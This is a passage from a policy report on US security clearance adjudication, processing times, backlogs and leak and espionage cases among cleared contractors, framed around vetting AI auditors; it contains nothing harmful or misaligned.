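Some of these guidelines would be particularly relevant to AI auditors. Guideline K covers proprietary information as well as government secrets, so an applicant who once leaked an employer's confidential documents would have to explain the leak. Guideline L covers paid or volunteer work for any organization that analyzes or publishes material on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. This could include a think tank researcher's work, though the concern goes away if a security office finds no conflict with the person's duties.

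Adjudicators weigh these concerns by judgment rather than by a score or formula. Under what SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept, they consider favorable and unfavorable information together and decide whether the applicant is, in the words of DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), "an acceptable security risk". They look at how serious the conduct was, its circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, and the person's age at the time. They also ask whether it was voluntary, what motivated it, whether the person has changed, whether someone could use it to pressure them, and how likely it is to happen again.

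A single serious concern can be enough to deny a clearance. Adjudicators must also resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so they can turn down someone who would probably have been trustworthy. A DCSA service called eVetting can decide the simplest cases automatically, without a human adjudicator. According to the Performance Accountability Council, 39 agencies had adopted eVetting by the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

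### A case of foreign family ties

Suppose the engineer was born in Shanghai, came to the United States for graduate school and became a citizen eight years ago. Her parents, both retired schoolteachers, still live in Shanghai. She phones them every week, sends them money and owns half of their apartment.

These facts raise a concern under Guideline B because a foreign government could put pressure on her through her parents, though nothing in them suggests disloyalty. Adjudicators consider which country the relatives live in, including whether it is known to target US citizens for sensitive information, which makes China a difficult country. Her share of the apartment could also count against her if it is a substantial part of what she owns.

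She can argue that her parents are retired teachers with no government role, so they are less likely to put her in a position where she has to choose between them and the United States. She could not argue that the contact is casual and infrequent, because she speaks to them every week. Her best argument is probably her ties to the United States. If she has a husband, children, a home and a career there, adjudicators may conclude that these ties are deep enough for her to resolve any conflict in the country's favor.

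The case could go either way. The same facts would probably cause little difficulty if her parents lived in Canada, but she would have a very poor chance if her brother worked for Chinese state security. SEAD 4 forbids discrimination based on national origin, and dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. The rule on doubt still disadvantages people with close family in certain countries the most, however well they have behaved.

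### A case of past drug use

A colleague on the Navy project took psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal under federal law, four or five times as a graduate student. He last took them three years ago, and he reports it on his SF 86.

Any misuse or purchase of a controlled substance can disqualify an applicant under Guideline H. SEAD 4 sets no fixed number of years after which old drug use stops mattering. Adjudicators ask whether the use happened so long ago, so rarely or in such circumstances that it is unlikely to recur. An applicant can strengthen his case by avoiding the people and places involved and by signing a statement that he will abstain and that any further use is grounds for revocation. An applicant who used drugs infrequently as a student, has stopped and was honest about it would have a reasonable chance.

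He would be in much more trouble if he said he planned to take mushrooms again, because a stated intention to continue is a separate ground for concern. A 2008 law, the Bond Amendment, also prohibits clearances for current unlawful drug users and addicts and allows no waiver. If he had left the mushrooms off the form, adjudicators would also consider the omission under Guideline E. He could limit the damage by correcting the form promptly, before anyone confronted him.

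In borderline cases, DCSA can also grant eligibility with conditions such as extra monitoring or counseling. According to a February 2024 DCSA fact sheet cited by Jones, this option covers five guidelines: sexual behavior, finances, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. The colleague might therefore get a conditional clearance, but the engineer with parents in Shanghai could not get one on the same terms because foreign influence is not on the list.

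### Signing the agreement and getting further approvals

Once DCSA finds the engineer eligible, she signs Standard Form 312, the nondisclosure agreement, in front of a witness who signs and dates it the same day. If she refused to sign, the company would have to deny her access to classified information and report the refusal. After signing, she can see the Secret material she needs for her part of the Navy project.

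A special access program limits an especially sensitive project to a restricted group. Access to such a program, or to SCI, requires a separate decision by the government authority responsible for it. Under the Bond Amendment, agencies may not give access to SCI, special access programs or restricted nuclear data to anyone who has served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, received a dishonorable discharge or been found mentally incompetent by a court or agency. Agencies can waive these bars in deserving cases, but they cannot waive the ban on current drug users.

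Some agencies also require a polygraph examination, which records physical reactions such as pulse and breathing while the person answers questions. If the examination reveals relevant information, investigators can widen their inquiries. Under SEAD 4, officials cannot take adverse action based on an examiner's reading of the results without other significant information. But refusing a polygraph that an agency is authorized to require will normally end the application.

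### Moving between agencies and employers

Under reciprocity, one agency should accept another's clearance without repeating the investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations applies this rule if the earlier investigation was at least as thorough as the new job requires and no significant adverse information has emerged since. A company may not ask one agency to clear someone whom another has already cleared or is still processing.

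The exceptions are considerable. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance*, now archived, lists clearances that agencies granted temporarily or as exceptions to the normal standards, and jobs that require a higher clearance level, a special access program or a different type of polygraph. A person who already holds a clearance may therefore need more vetting to move from a defense project to an intelligence one.

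Transfers within the Defense Department are much simpler. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) says DCSA takes up to two days to authorize one. If the engineer's project ended but she stayed with the company, the company could end her access and later restore it without a new investigation, as long as she remained eligible and no adverse information had emerged. If she had a break in employment, a new employer might be able to use her eligibility if it had not lapsed.

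This makes people who already hold clearances more valuable to employers than equally skilled people who don't. An audit firm that had to use cleared staff would probably recruit many of them from defense contractors and intelligence agencies, at least at first.

### Continuous vetting and the duty to report

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. In April 2026, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended these reinvestigations for contractor staff, and DCSA (2026) announced the change in May. Contractor staff at every clearance level must now submit an updated questionnaire every five years, and automated systems check records about them in between. If a check finds something, such as an arrest or a serious debt, the system alerts security staff, who decide whether to investigate.

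About 948,000 industry employees are in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Most of the alerts it generates appear to be minor. The Department of Homeland Security told the industrial security advisory committee in September that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It rated 92 percent low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high.

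The Performance Accountability Council reports that the number of alerts at DCSA waiting for investigators to resolve an issue rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told the September meeting that unresolved alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new jobs or programs. She asked for expected processing times and for company security officers to have a role in resolving alerts. DCSA's representative said the agency sometimes had trouble reaching the people concerned.

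Continuous vetting should find problems sooner than a check every several years, but it depends on what the databases contain, so it can detect an arrest or an unpaid debt but will usually miss a change of loyalty or a quiet approach from a foreign agent. Improvements to the system are also behind schedule. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor" because of these delays, and it does not expect to reach the most advanced version of continuous vetting for the national security workforce until fiscal 2028.

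Cleared people have to report on themselves. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) applied SEAD 3, a government-wide reporting directive, to all cleared contractor staff. The directive covers personal travel abroad and close or continuing relationships with foreign nationals, among other matters. Companies under the Defense Department had until August 2022 to begin reporting foreign travel.

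The engineer must now report a trip to see her parents or a new relationship with a foreign citizen. She can lose her clearance just for failing to disclose a foreign tie when required, while prompt reporting counts in her favor. Her employer must also report on her for as long as she remains eligible, even if she no longer has access to anything classified.

### Denial, hearing and appeal

If DCSA intends to deny or revoke a contractor employee's clearance, it sends a statement of reasons that lists the allegations against them. The case then goes to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which decides contested cases for contractor staff. Jones, in *DOHA Hearings*, sets out the procedure:

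1. The employee has 20 days from receiving the statement to send a sworn answer that admits or denies each allegation. They should request a hearing in this answer if they want one.
2. If neither side asks for a hearing, a judge decides on the documents. The employee has 30 days to respond to the government's file.
3. At a hearing, usually on Microsoft Teams, a government lawyer presents the case against the employee, who can bring a lawyer at their own expense. Both sides can cross-examine witnesses.
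4. The losing side has 15 days from the date of the decision to file a notice of appeal, and 45 days from the same date to submit its arguments.
5. A panel of three appeal judges looks for harmful errors in the decision. It can uphold the decision, reverse it or send it back.

The hearing gives the employee a real opportunity to respond, but the rules favor the government. The government needs only "substantial evidence" for its allegations, which is a lower standard than showing they are more likely true than not. The employee must then explain or mitigate the facts, and bears the final burden of persuading the judge. The judge is a Defense Department attorney who cannot compel witnesses to attend, so a supervisor whose testimony would help the employee may decline to appear.

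Appeals exclude new evidence, with narrow exceptions such as documents that the employee sent but the judge never received. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016), which cover that department's own cases, also exclude it and cite the Defense office as a precedent. If a case depends partly on evidence the employee could not confront, only the secretary of defense can make the final decision against the employee, after personally reviewing the record. This protection addresses the problem in *Greene v. McElroy*.

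In one case Jones describes, a software engineer at a defense contractor received a statement of reasons in May 2025, testified by video and lost in January 2026. The process took 266 days, including 43 when a government shutdown furloughed the judges. An employee who loses must wait a year after the judge's original decision and then have an employer apply again. The decision removes access to classified information at every level, though it is not legally a finding of disloyalty, and the employee has little chance of overturning it on the merits in court.

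The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) does not decide whether someone may have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) or enter a special access program. If an intelligence agency refuses a contractor's employee SCI access, the employee must contest the refusal through that agency's procedure, although DOHA can still hear a dispute over their underlying Secret or Top Secret eligibility.

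### How often applicants fail

The government does not publish a current denial rate for contractor staff. The closest recent figure Jones found is from fiscal 2021, when DCSA's adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2 percent. Those cases include not only initial applications but also alerts about people who already had clearances and decisions about general fitness for government work, so the rate for first-time applicants could be considerably higher.

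In fiscal 2015, the last year for which the government published denial rates for named intelligence agencies, the CIA denied 8.5 percent of initial cases, the National Security Agency 6.1 percent, and the FBI 0.1 percent. Part of the difference arose because the FBI could drop unsuitable applicants earlier without recording a clearance denial.

Of the 486 contractor denials in the 2017 letter, 378 involved financial problems, 102 personal conduct, 66 drug use, 63 criminal conduct and 33 foreign influence. Some cases involved several guidelines. Only two involved mental health, which worries many applicants. In more than 2.3 million actions between 2012 and 2018, the Defense Department's adjudicators denied or revoked just 12 clearances for psychological issues alone.

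More recent official data may not be reliable enough to improve on these figures. Jones reports that GAO checked 305 clearance statistics for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. One agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions for contractors when its case records showed 142. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals posts individual decisions, including nearly 70 from its appeal board in 2026, but publishes no totals for wins and losses.

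Even an accurate denial rate would leave out people who never apply because they expect to fail, and those whom employers never put forward. Defense contractors often consider whether candidates could get a clearance when recruiting. A low denial rate among their applicants is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers would be cleared, particularly those with close family abroad or recent drug use.

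## How long clearances take and why backlogs form

The engineer on the Navy project would probably wait more than six months for her Secret clearance. On September 2, 2026, DCSA gave the industrial security advisory committee its latest average times for contractor staff applying for a first clearance, which the job site ClearanceJobs reported:

| Phase | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
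| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

At both levels, officials take longer to decide than investigators take to collect the facts. A Top Secret investigation is much more thorough than a Secret one, yet it adds only 38 days. OpenAI's first outside assessors planned to stay between six weeks and four months, so an audit like theirs could end before a new applicant received even a Secret clearance.

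### Why official figures disagree

Other official figures are much lower, mainly because agencies have usually reported the average for the fastest 90 percent of cases. If nine applicants wait 100 days each and one waits 600, the average for the fastest 90 percent is 100 days, but the average for all ten is 150. DCSA's September figures cover all cases, in line with new government-wide standards.

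Under the old method, contractor staff waited an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025), according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The September averages are higher, but the change of method could account for some or all of the difference, so they don't show whether waits got longer during 2026.

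Average waits also depend on which applicants are counted. For the same quarter, the ClearedJobs.Net guide *DCSA Processing Times* gives government-wide averages of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, the latter down from 104 in the previous official report. Contractor staff evidently waited much longer than the average Secret applicant, so the industry figures are a better basis for an audit firm's planning.

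For the investigation alone, the Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA took 60 days at the Top Secret level and 40 at the Secret level in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, again for the fastest 90 percent of cases. The council expects its numbers to get worse when it starts counting all cases later in the year. In June, a DCSA official told DiMolfetta that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours". That can only be true of particular tasks or very simple cases, because the average Top Secret investigation for industry still takes 97 days.

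The 60-day average for Top Secret investigations just meets the government's target for fiscal 2026, while the 40-day average for Secret ones is twice the target. The total wait for a Top Secret clearance averaged 206 days across the government in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO (Czyz, 2026). Both numbers refer to the fastest 90 percent of cases.

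### Errors in the published times

Many of the older figures were also wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 42 timeliness statistics from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, with errors of 1 to 63 percent. A third of the statistics were off by 20 percent or more. GAO did not choose the seven agencies to represent the whole government, but together they report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances.

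Thirty of the 36 errors had the same cause. Agencies were supposed to set aside the 10 percent of cases with the longest total times, then use the remaining cases to calculate the average for every phase. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10 percent separately for each phase. A case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication could therefore count toward the investigation average but not the adjudication average, which made each phase look faster than it was. At the General Services Administration, for example, the reported average for initiation was 28 days when the correct figure was 36. The mistake also made the Defense Department appear to have met a goal for contractor staff that it had missed.

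DCSA used this method from fiscal 2020 and corrected it from the start of fiscal 2025, so comparisons across those years are unreliable. At least part of any apparent slowdown after the correction may come from the change in method.

The official timeline also began only when an applicant submitted the questionnaire, so it left out the 3 to 10 days that people typically need to complete it. Correcting a faulty form could take another 2 to 5 days. The new standards were due to count this time from fiscal 2026.

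### The backlog since 2014

The government had about 190,000 background investigations pending in August 2014. The next month it decided not to renew its contracts with USIS, its largest supplier of investigations, and it could not replace the lost capacity quickly. In January 2018, GAO added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programs, partly because of the delays. By April 2018, the number of pending investigations had grown to about 725,000.

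The backlog fell to around 200,000 by early 2020, shortly after DCSA took over most of the work. It then rose to roughly 259,000 in the last quarter of fiscal 2024, according to ClearedJobs.Net's *What DCSA Actually Does*. DCSA responded with overtime and changes a special task force had recommended. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does it Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025) found that average waits for contractor staff stayed fairly flat even as pending cases fell. This is not surprising, because when an agency closes its oldest cases, their long waits count toward that quarter's average.

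The inventory had fallen to 98,000 by January 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR (Legacy Metrics)* (2026) attributes the decline to DCSA's reforms. But requests for new investigations, including from industry, increased in February, and the inventory passed 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year. That is still far below the 2018 peak, even after allowing for the reinvestigations included in the older count.

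Inventory includes every open case, even those investigators are working on without delay, so some inventory is normal. It becomes a backlog when cases arrive faster than the agency can finish them.

### How a small surge makes a long queue

A result from queueing theory called Little's law connects the size of a queue to the time people spend in it:

**cases waiting = cases arriving per day × average days each case takes**

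If 10 cases arrive each day and each takes 30 days, about 300 will be open at any time. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for averages over a period in which arrivals and completions roughly balance. Dividing the number of open cases by the number that arrive each day therefore gives the average time a case stays open.

DCSA conducts around 2 million investigations a year, according to Czyz, or about 5,500 a day. Dividing the 98,000 cases open in January by this daily rate gives an average of about 18 days per case. This is much shorter than the wait for a Top Secret investigation because the 2 million include many simple checks for low-risk jobs.

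Between January and the end of June, the inventory grew by about 54,000 cases, or 55 percent. Spread over five months, that is only about 360 more arrivals than completions each day, less than 7 percent of DCSA's daily output. If DCSA kept finishing 5,500 cases a day, the average time in the queue would rise to 152,000 ÷ 5,500, or about 28 days.

Recovery is slow for the same reason. Suppose demand returned to its earlier level and DCSA completed 5 percent more cases than arrived, a surplus of 275 a day. Returning the backlog to its January level would take 54,000 ÷ 275 days, or more than six months.

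This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats all cases as alike and assumes steady output. Published investigation times have changed little. Between the second and third quarters, the average for the fastest 90 percent of cases rose from 57 to 60 days at the Top Secret level and fell from 44 to 40 at the Secret level. DCSA may have increased its output, or the delays may not have appeared yet because the averages include only finished cases. The Performance Accountability Council treats inventory as an early sign of future waiting times.

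### The queue moved to adjudication

For contractor staff, much of the improvement in investigations turned into a longer wait at the next stage. DCSA's slides in the March 2026 minutes from NISPPAC show how many industry cases were pending:

| Stage | End of September 2025 | February 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, in investigation | 12,300 | 4,900 |
| Secret, in investigation | 11,500 | 8,600 |
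| Top Secret, in adjudication | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Secret, in adjudication | 4,200 | 9,100 |
| Total | 29,600 | 25,600 |

The number of cases under investigation fell by 43 percent, but the total fell by only 14 percent because the number waiting for a decision more than doubled. By Little's law, if adjudicators kept working at the same pace, the average wait for a decision would eventually double too.

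Donna McLeod, a senior DCSA policy adviser, told the committee that the agency's push to finish investigations had sent its adjudicators a massive influx of cases. They were trying to close the straightforward ones quickly, and McLeod expected a significant improvement by the next quarter. The September averages of 126 and 117 days suggest that adjudication was still the main bottleneck, although the change of method rules out an exact comparison.

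Closing easy cases first helps the most people soonest but delays the difficult ones, so applicants with family abroad or a complicated financial history are likely to wait longer than average. Most people in the queue will eventually be approved. The head of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told the same meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

### The delayed computer system

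Much of the government's plan for faster decisions depends on software that is years late. In 2015, hackers stole vetting files and other sensitive data on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background checks. In 2016, the Defense Department began building a replacement system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which it expected to finish in 2019.

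It missed that date and several later ones. Czyz reports that the department had spent $2.4 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, about $1.1 billion of it on developing NBIS and the rest on keeping the old systems running. DCSA paused the project in early 2024 and switched from building entirely new infrastructure to modernizing the old systems. It now expects to finish development in fiscal 2027 and to spend another $2.2 billion from fiscal 2025 through 2031.

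GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA has not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or how likely delays are. The program's managers replied that such methods don't suit software developed in small steps and revised along the way. They may be right about some of GAO's criteria, but there is little reason to trust the new date given the project's record.

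The delays have held up Trusted Workforce 2.0, the wider reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. Its leaders planned to finish by the end of fiscal 2026 and now aim for the end of fiscal 2028. At least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on NBIS slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

A finished NBIS should let software approve more low-risk cases and free adjudicators for complex ones. ClearanceJobs reports that wider use of automated rules to grant interim Secret clearances is also planned for the near term. Both changes would ease the current bottleneck. But DCSA cut its inventory by more than half without the finished system, so wait times must depend on more than NBIS.

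### Alerts compete with new applicants

Continuous vetting has replaced most of the old reinvestigations, but it generates alerts that need review. Czyz reports that the number of these alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025.

Most alerts need little work, but those that raise a real question go to investigators and join the same inventory as new applications. The number of these cases grew by 18,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, about a third of the inventory's total growth. The rest of the growth came largely from the military and from agencies hiring for seasonal and critical jobs or upgrading positions. An AI auditor applying for the first time would therefore compete for investigators' time with seasonal workers and people who got their clearances years ago.

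ClearanceJobs notes that the usual statistics track applications, so they may not show the job moves that unresolved alerts delay. Losing one cleared specialist for a few months could hurt a small audit firm as much as a slow first application.

Faulty paperwork seems to be a minor cause of delay. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, DCSA rejected 3.4 percent of packages at initiation in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, and each rejection added an average of 12.5 days. Averaged across all applicants, the delay is less than half a day.

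### USIS and the cost of speed

The government has already seen what can happen when an investigations company has strong reasons to finish cases quickly. US Investigations Services (USIS) was part of OPM until the government privatized it in 1996, and it then became OPM's largest investigations contractor. Its contract required it to review each file for completeness before sending it to OPM, which paid for the files USIS delivered.

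In 2011 a former USIS manager, Blake Percival, sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud on the government's behalf. The Justice Department joined the case. Its complaint, filed in January 2014, alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012 USIS had sent OPM at least 665,000 investigations as finished without fully reviewing them, about 40 percent of its cases in that period. Staff called the practice "dumping" or "flushing", and the complaint alleged that senior managers used it to meet revenue targets.

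USIS's parent company settled in August 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that it said OPM owed it. The settlement included no finding of liability, so the figure of 665,000 remains an allegation. The figure also doesn't measure how many people received clearances they should not have had, because the missing step was a check on the investigators' work, and much of that work may have been sound.

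The case is still good evidence that the number of completed files is a poor measure of a vetting system. It also shows that poor quality can cause delays later, since the loss of USIS helped produce the 2018 backlog.

Officials at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told GAO that, of the data they collect, they use only timeliness data to assess progress toward their goals. Shorter investigation times are therefore weak evidence that vetting has improved, since they could result from better use of electronic records or from investigators asking fewer questions.

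### Who pays

Contractors do not pay for their employees' investigations. DCSA charges its government customers a standard price per investigation to recover its costs, and the Defense Department pays for investigations of contractor staff in its part of the program. In recent years a Top Secret investigation has cost more than $5,000 and a Secret one a few hundred dollars.

The government also pays to oversee the companies. DCSA spent over $160 million on its industrial security mission in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Improved Risk Management and Stakeholder Engagement Needed* (2026). That is roughly $13,000 for each of the about 12,500 cleared facilities.

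Waiting can cost much more. An employer may have to pay a specialist for months before that person can do the job, and sometimes the government pays for idle time too. Jeff Spinnanger, a Defense Department official, said at the March meeting that staff who already have a contract and the right eligibility can wait again for an agency to admit them to SCI. Their employers bill the government for that time even if they spend it "reading a newspaper" (NISPPAC, 2026). An Air Force pilot program cut this wait by 60 to 80 percent, which Spinnanger said saved about $100 million a year.

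### From no clearance to classified work

For a company with no clearances, these waits come one after another. Suppose that on January 4, 2027, DCSA accepts a sponsor's request to clear a small company. The company will use classified information only at a government site, so it doesn't need its own secure room. The dates below use the September averages and assume that none of the managers or staff already has a clearance.

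| Step | Secret | Top Secret | Basis and overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponsor and get its request accepted | Before January 4, 2027 | Before January 4, 2027 | No published duration |
| Submit managers' forms | February 18, 2027 | February 18, 2027 | Deadline of 45 days; overlaps with work on the company's own package |
| Review foreign ownership and agree on any remedy | During the next step | During the next step | DCSA aims for a 45-day average for remedies; overlaps with managers' vetting |
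| Clear the managers | September 3, 2027 | October 19, 2027 | 197 or 243 days |
| Decide on the company | Same day at the earliest | Same day at the earliest | No duration in DCSA's March figures; counted here as zero |
| Clear the other staff | March 18, 2028 | June 18, 2028 | Another 197 or 243 days; no overlap assumed |

The company would need more than 14 months to be ready for Secret work and more than 17 for Top Secret. An average case would probably take longer, because these figures exclude the search for a sponsor and any time DCSA needs for its final decision on the company.

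A company can shorten the wait by appointing managers who already have clearances. For Secret work, the other staff might then be ready around September 2027 if DCSA approved the company soon after receiving its forms. Interim clearances could also save months, but a company cannot promise a client that it will get them.

Work that needs a secure room takes longer. Industry representatives reported in March that accrediting a room took 12 to 18 months. According to their slides, this was due to a backlog at a single accrediting organization, so other companies may wait less. If the Top Secret company waited that long after getting its facility clearance, its room would be ready between October 2028 and April 2029. Staff clearances would overlap with this step. Authorizing a classified computer system takes another 64 days on average, so work would start between December 2028 and June 2029.

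Spinnanger's own estimate is longer. He told the March meeting that facility and computer approvals now happen in sequence, and that once the government has defined what it needs, a company could reasonably expect to wait 48 months before it can perform SCI work. He gave no breakdown of the 48 months, and the estimate may describe a bad case more than a typical one.

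## Leaks and espionage by cleared contractor staff

The long wait for a clearance is worthwhile only if cleared people are less likely to betray secrets than others who could do the same job. Nobody has tested this directly, because doing so would mean giving secrets to rejected applicants. The evidence consists of criminal cases, several government studies of known spies, and calculations about rare events.

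An article in a CIA journal distinguishes leaking from espionage. Leakers make classified information public, usually through the press or the internet, while in espionage a foreign service tries to keep the transfer secret and ongoing. Most leakers are not paid. An AI auditor who believes the public should know about a dangerous model has a motive to leak that a background check for foreign ties would not detect.

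### Leaks to the press

Edward Snowden worked for two contractors, Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton, at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii. He had a Top Secret clearance with SCI access, and as a systems administrator he could reach much more than his tasks required. A 2016 review by the House Intelligence Committee found that he began downloading documents in bulk in July 2012 and removed about 1.5 million, though he seems to have given journalists far fewer. The NSA did not stop him before he left for Hong Kong in May 2013, and newspapers began publishing the documents in June. USIS, which the Justice Department later accused of skipping reviews, had carried out his last reinvestigation in 2011.

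Reality Winner, an Air Force veteran with a Top Secret clearance, was a linguist for the contractor Pluribus International at an NSA site in Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a classified report on Russian hacking around the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The FBI arrested her less than four weeks later. Records showed that six people had printed the report and only she, of the six, had emailed the site from her work computer. She admitted to agents that she had no need to know what was in the report. A judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

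Federal prosecutors charged at least two more contractor employees over press leaks in 2026, though the prosecutors' accounts are allegations. *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, describes the case against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer and IT specialist with Top Secret and SCI access. Prosecutors say that from October 2025 he searched databases of intelligence reports without authorization, pasted screenshots into Word documents to hide his activity, and carried printouts out of a secure facility. They say a reporter used the material in at least five articles. By January 8, according to prosecutors, investigators were watching him print documents in his cubicle.

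In October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer at a CIA contractor. He too had Top Secret and SCI access. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), he "reached far outside his own duties" for secrets and gave them to a romantic partner who ran an online publication. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) adds that he allegedly opened classified reports repeatedly.

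### A hoarder

Harold Martin worked for at least seven contractors between 1993 and 2016, with clearances up to Top Secret and SCI, and from the late 1990s he took classified material home. When agents searched his Maryland property in August 2016, they found papers and drives in his house, his car and a shed. Prosecutors put the digital material at about 50 terabytes. They did not show that he had leaked any material or spied. He pleaded guilty to unlawfully keeping national defense information and received nine years in prison. During the nearly twenty years he took material home, people with Top Secret clearances were supposed to be reinvestigated every five years.

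### Espionage and sales to foreign buyers

Abraham Lemma, an IT contractor at the National Reconnaissance Office, the State Department and the Justice Department, pleaded guilty on November 3, 2026 to conspiring to pass secrets to Ethiopia. The Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) says he had a Top Secret clearance and used his administrator access to remove dozens of documents, notes and photographs, some of them at the SCI level. He began in 2021 and continued until his arrest in August 2023. Much of the material concerned an armed conflict in Ethiopia, and he hoped Ethiopian officials would use it to kill paramilitary fighters. He has agreed to a prison term between 10 years and just under 22 years.

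Benjamin Bishop's case shows how much monitoring can depend on clearance holders reporting honestly. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) recounts that Bishop, a retired Army officer, worked as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii, with Top Secret and SCI access. In June 2011 he met a Chinese graduate student at a defense conference. They became lovers, and he told her about nuclear war plans and missile defenses. He had to report his foreign contacts, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name. The FBI arrested him in March 2013, and he was sentenced to 87 months in prison.

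Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and selected allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, published in February 2026, he admitted stealing eight components of these tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. The broker agreed in contracts to pay him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and his employer lost $35 million.

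Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the Justice Department described Williams's employer as a cleared contractor. Williams was the company's general manager, and its clearance did not stop him from selling its property. Prosecutors did not say whether he had a US clearance, and as a foreign citizen he could not have had an ordinary one. They charged him with stealing trade secrets, so his case is the closest of these to the theft of a model's weights.

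### Which safeguards failed

The last column of this table is a judgment from the published facts.

| Person | Time from first known offense to discovery or arrest | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snowden | About 11 months | Need-to-know and monitoring |
| Winner | Under 4 weeks | Need-to-know |
| Perez-Lugones (charged) | About 3 months | Need-to-know |
| Brinksman (charged) | Not announced | Need-to-know |
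| Martin | Nearly 20 years | Monitoring and repeat vetting |
| Lemma | More than 2 years | Need-to-know and monitoring |
| Bishop | Under 2 years | Monitoring, which relied on his own reports |
| Williams | About 3 years | Monitoring |

The last column omits initial vetting because nothing published suggests that any of these people was planning a crime when first cleared. Perez-Lugones held a clearance in the Navy and then worked as a contractor from 2002, so he had been trusted for over two decades before the alleged leaks. Need-to-know failed in most cases. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security*, part of a report to Congress on government secrecy, observed that agencies seldom applied the principle strictly outside special access programs. The later cases suggest this is still a problem.

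Snowden, Lemma, Perez-Lugones and Brinksman all ran or built computer systems. People in such jobs often need broad access, as would an AI auditor examining a company's models, training data and internal records. Limiting what auditors can copy may therefore protect a company more than investigating their backgrounds.

Government employees also betray secrets, as in the case of Nathan Laatsch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who pleaded guilty in August 2026 to trying to pass classified information to a foreign government. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI intercepted the material by setting up a dead drop, a hiding place where Laatsch thought he was leaving it for that government.

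### What studies of American spies found

The largest public collection of cases comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after a series of spy scandals. Herbig's study for the center covers 209 Americans who began spying or related crimes between 1947 and 2015. It relies on open sources and counts leaks and illegal exports as well as classic espionage. It includes some people who were never convicted, such as defectors, if the evidence against them was clear.

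| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Contractor staff | 8 (12%) | 8 (11%) | 14 (21%) |
| Had a clearance when they began | 51 (75%) | 50 (68%) | 37 (55%) |
| Had no clearance when they began | 12 (18%) | 21 (28%) | 29 (43%) |

(The study could not establish the clearance status of the remaining nine people.)

Contractors' share of offenders almost doubled after 1990. Herbig attributes this to the government hiring contractors after the September 11 attacks and so giving more of them access to secrets. There is little sign that contractors are less trustworthy than government staff. Excluding people in unrelated jobs, such as a pizza parlor clerk, contractors made up 14 of the 45 most recent offenders, or 31 percent. Industry employees make up about a quarter of the people in continuous vetting today. The two figures cover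 different periods, and with so few cases the gap could easily be due to chance.

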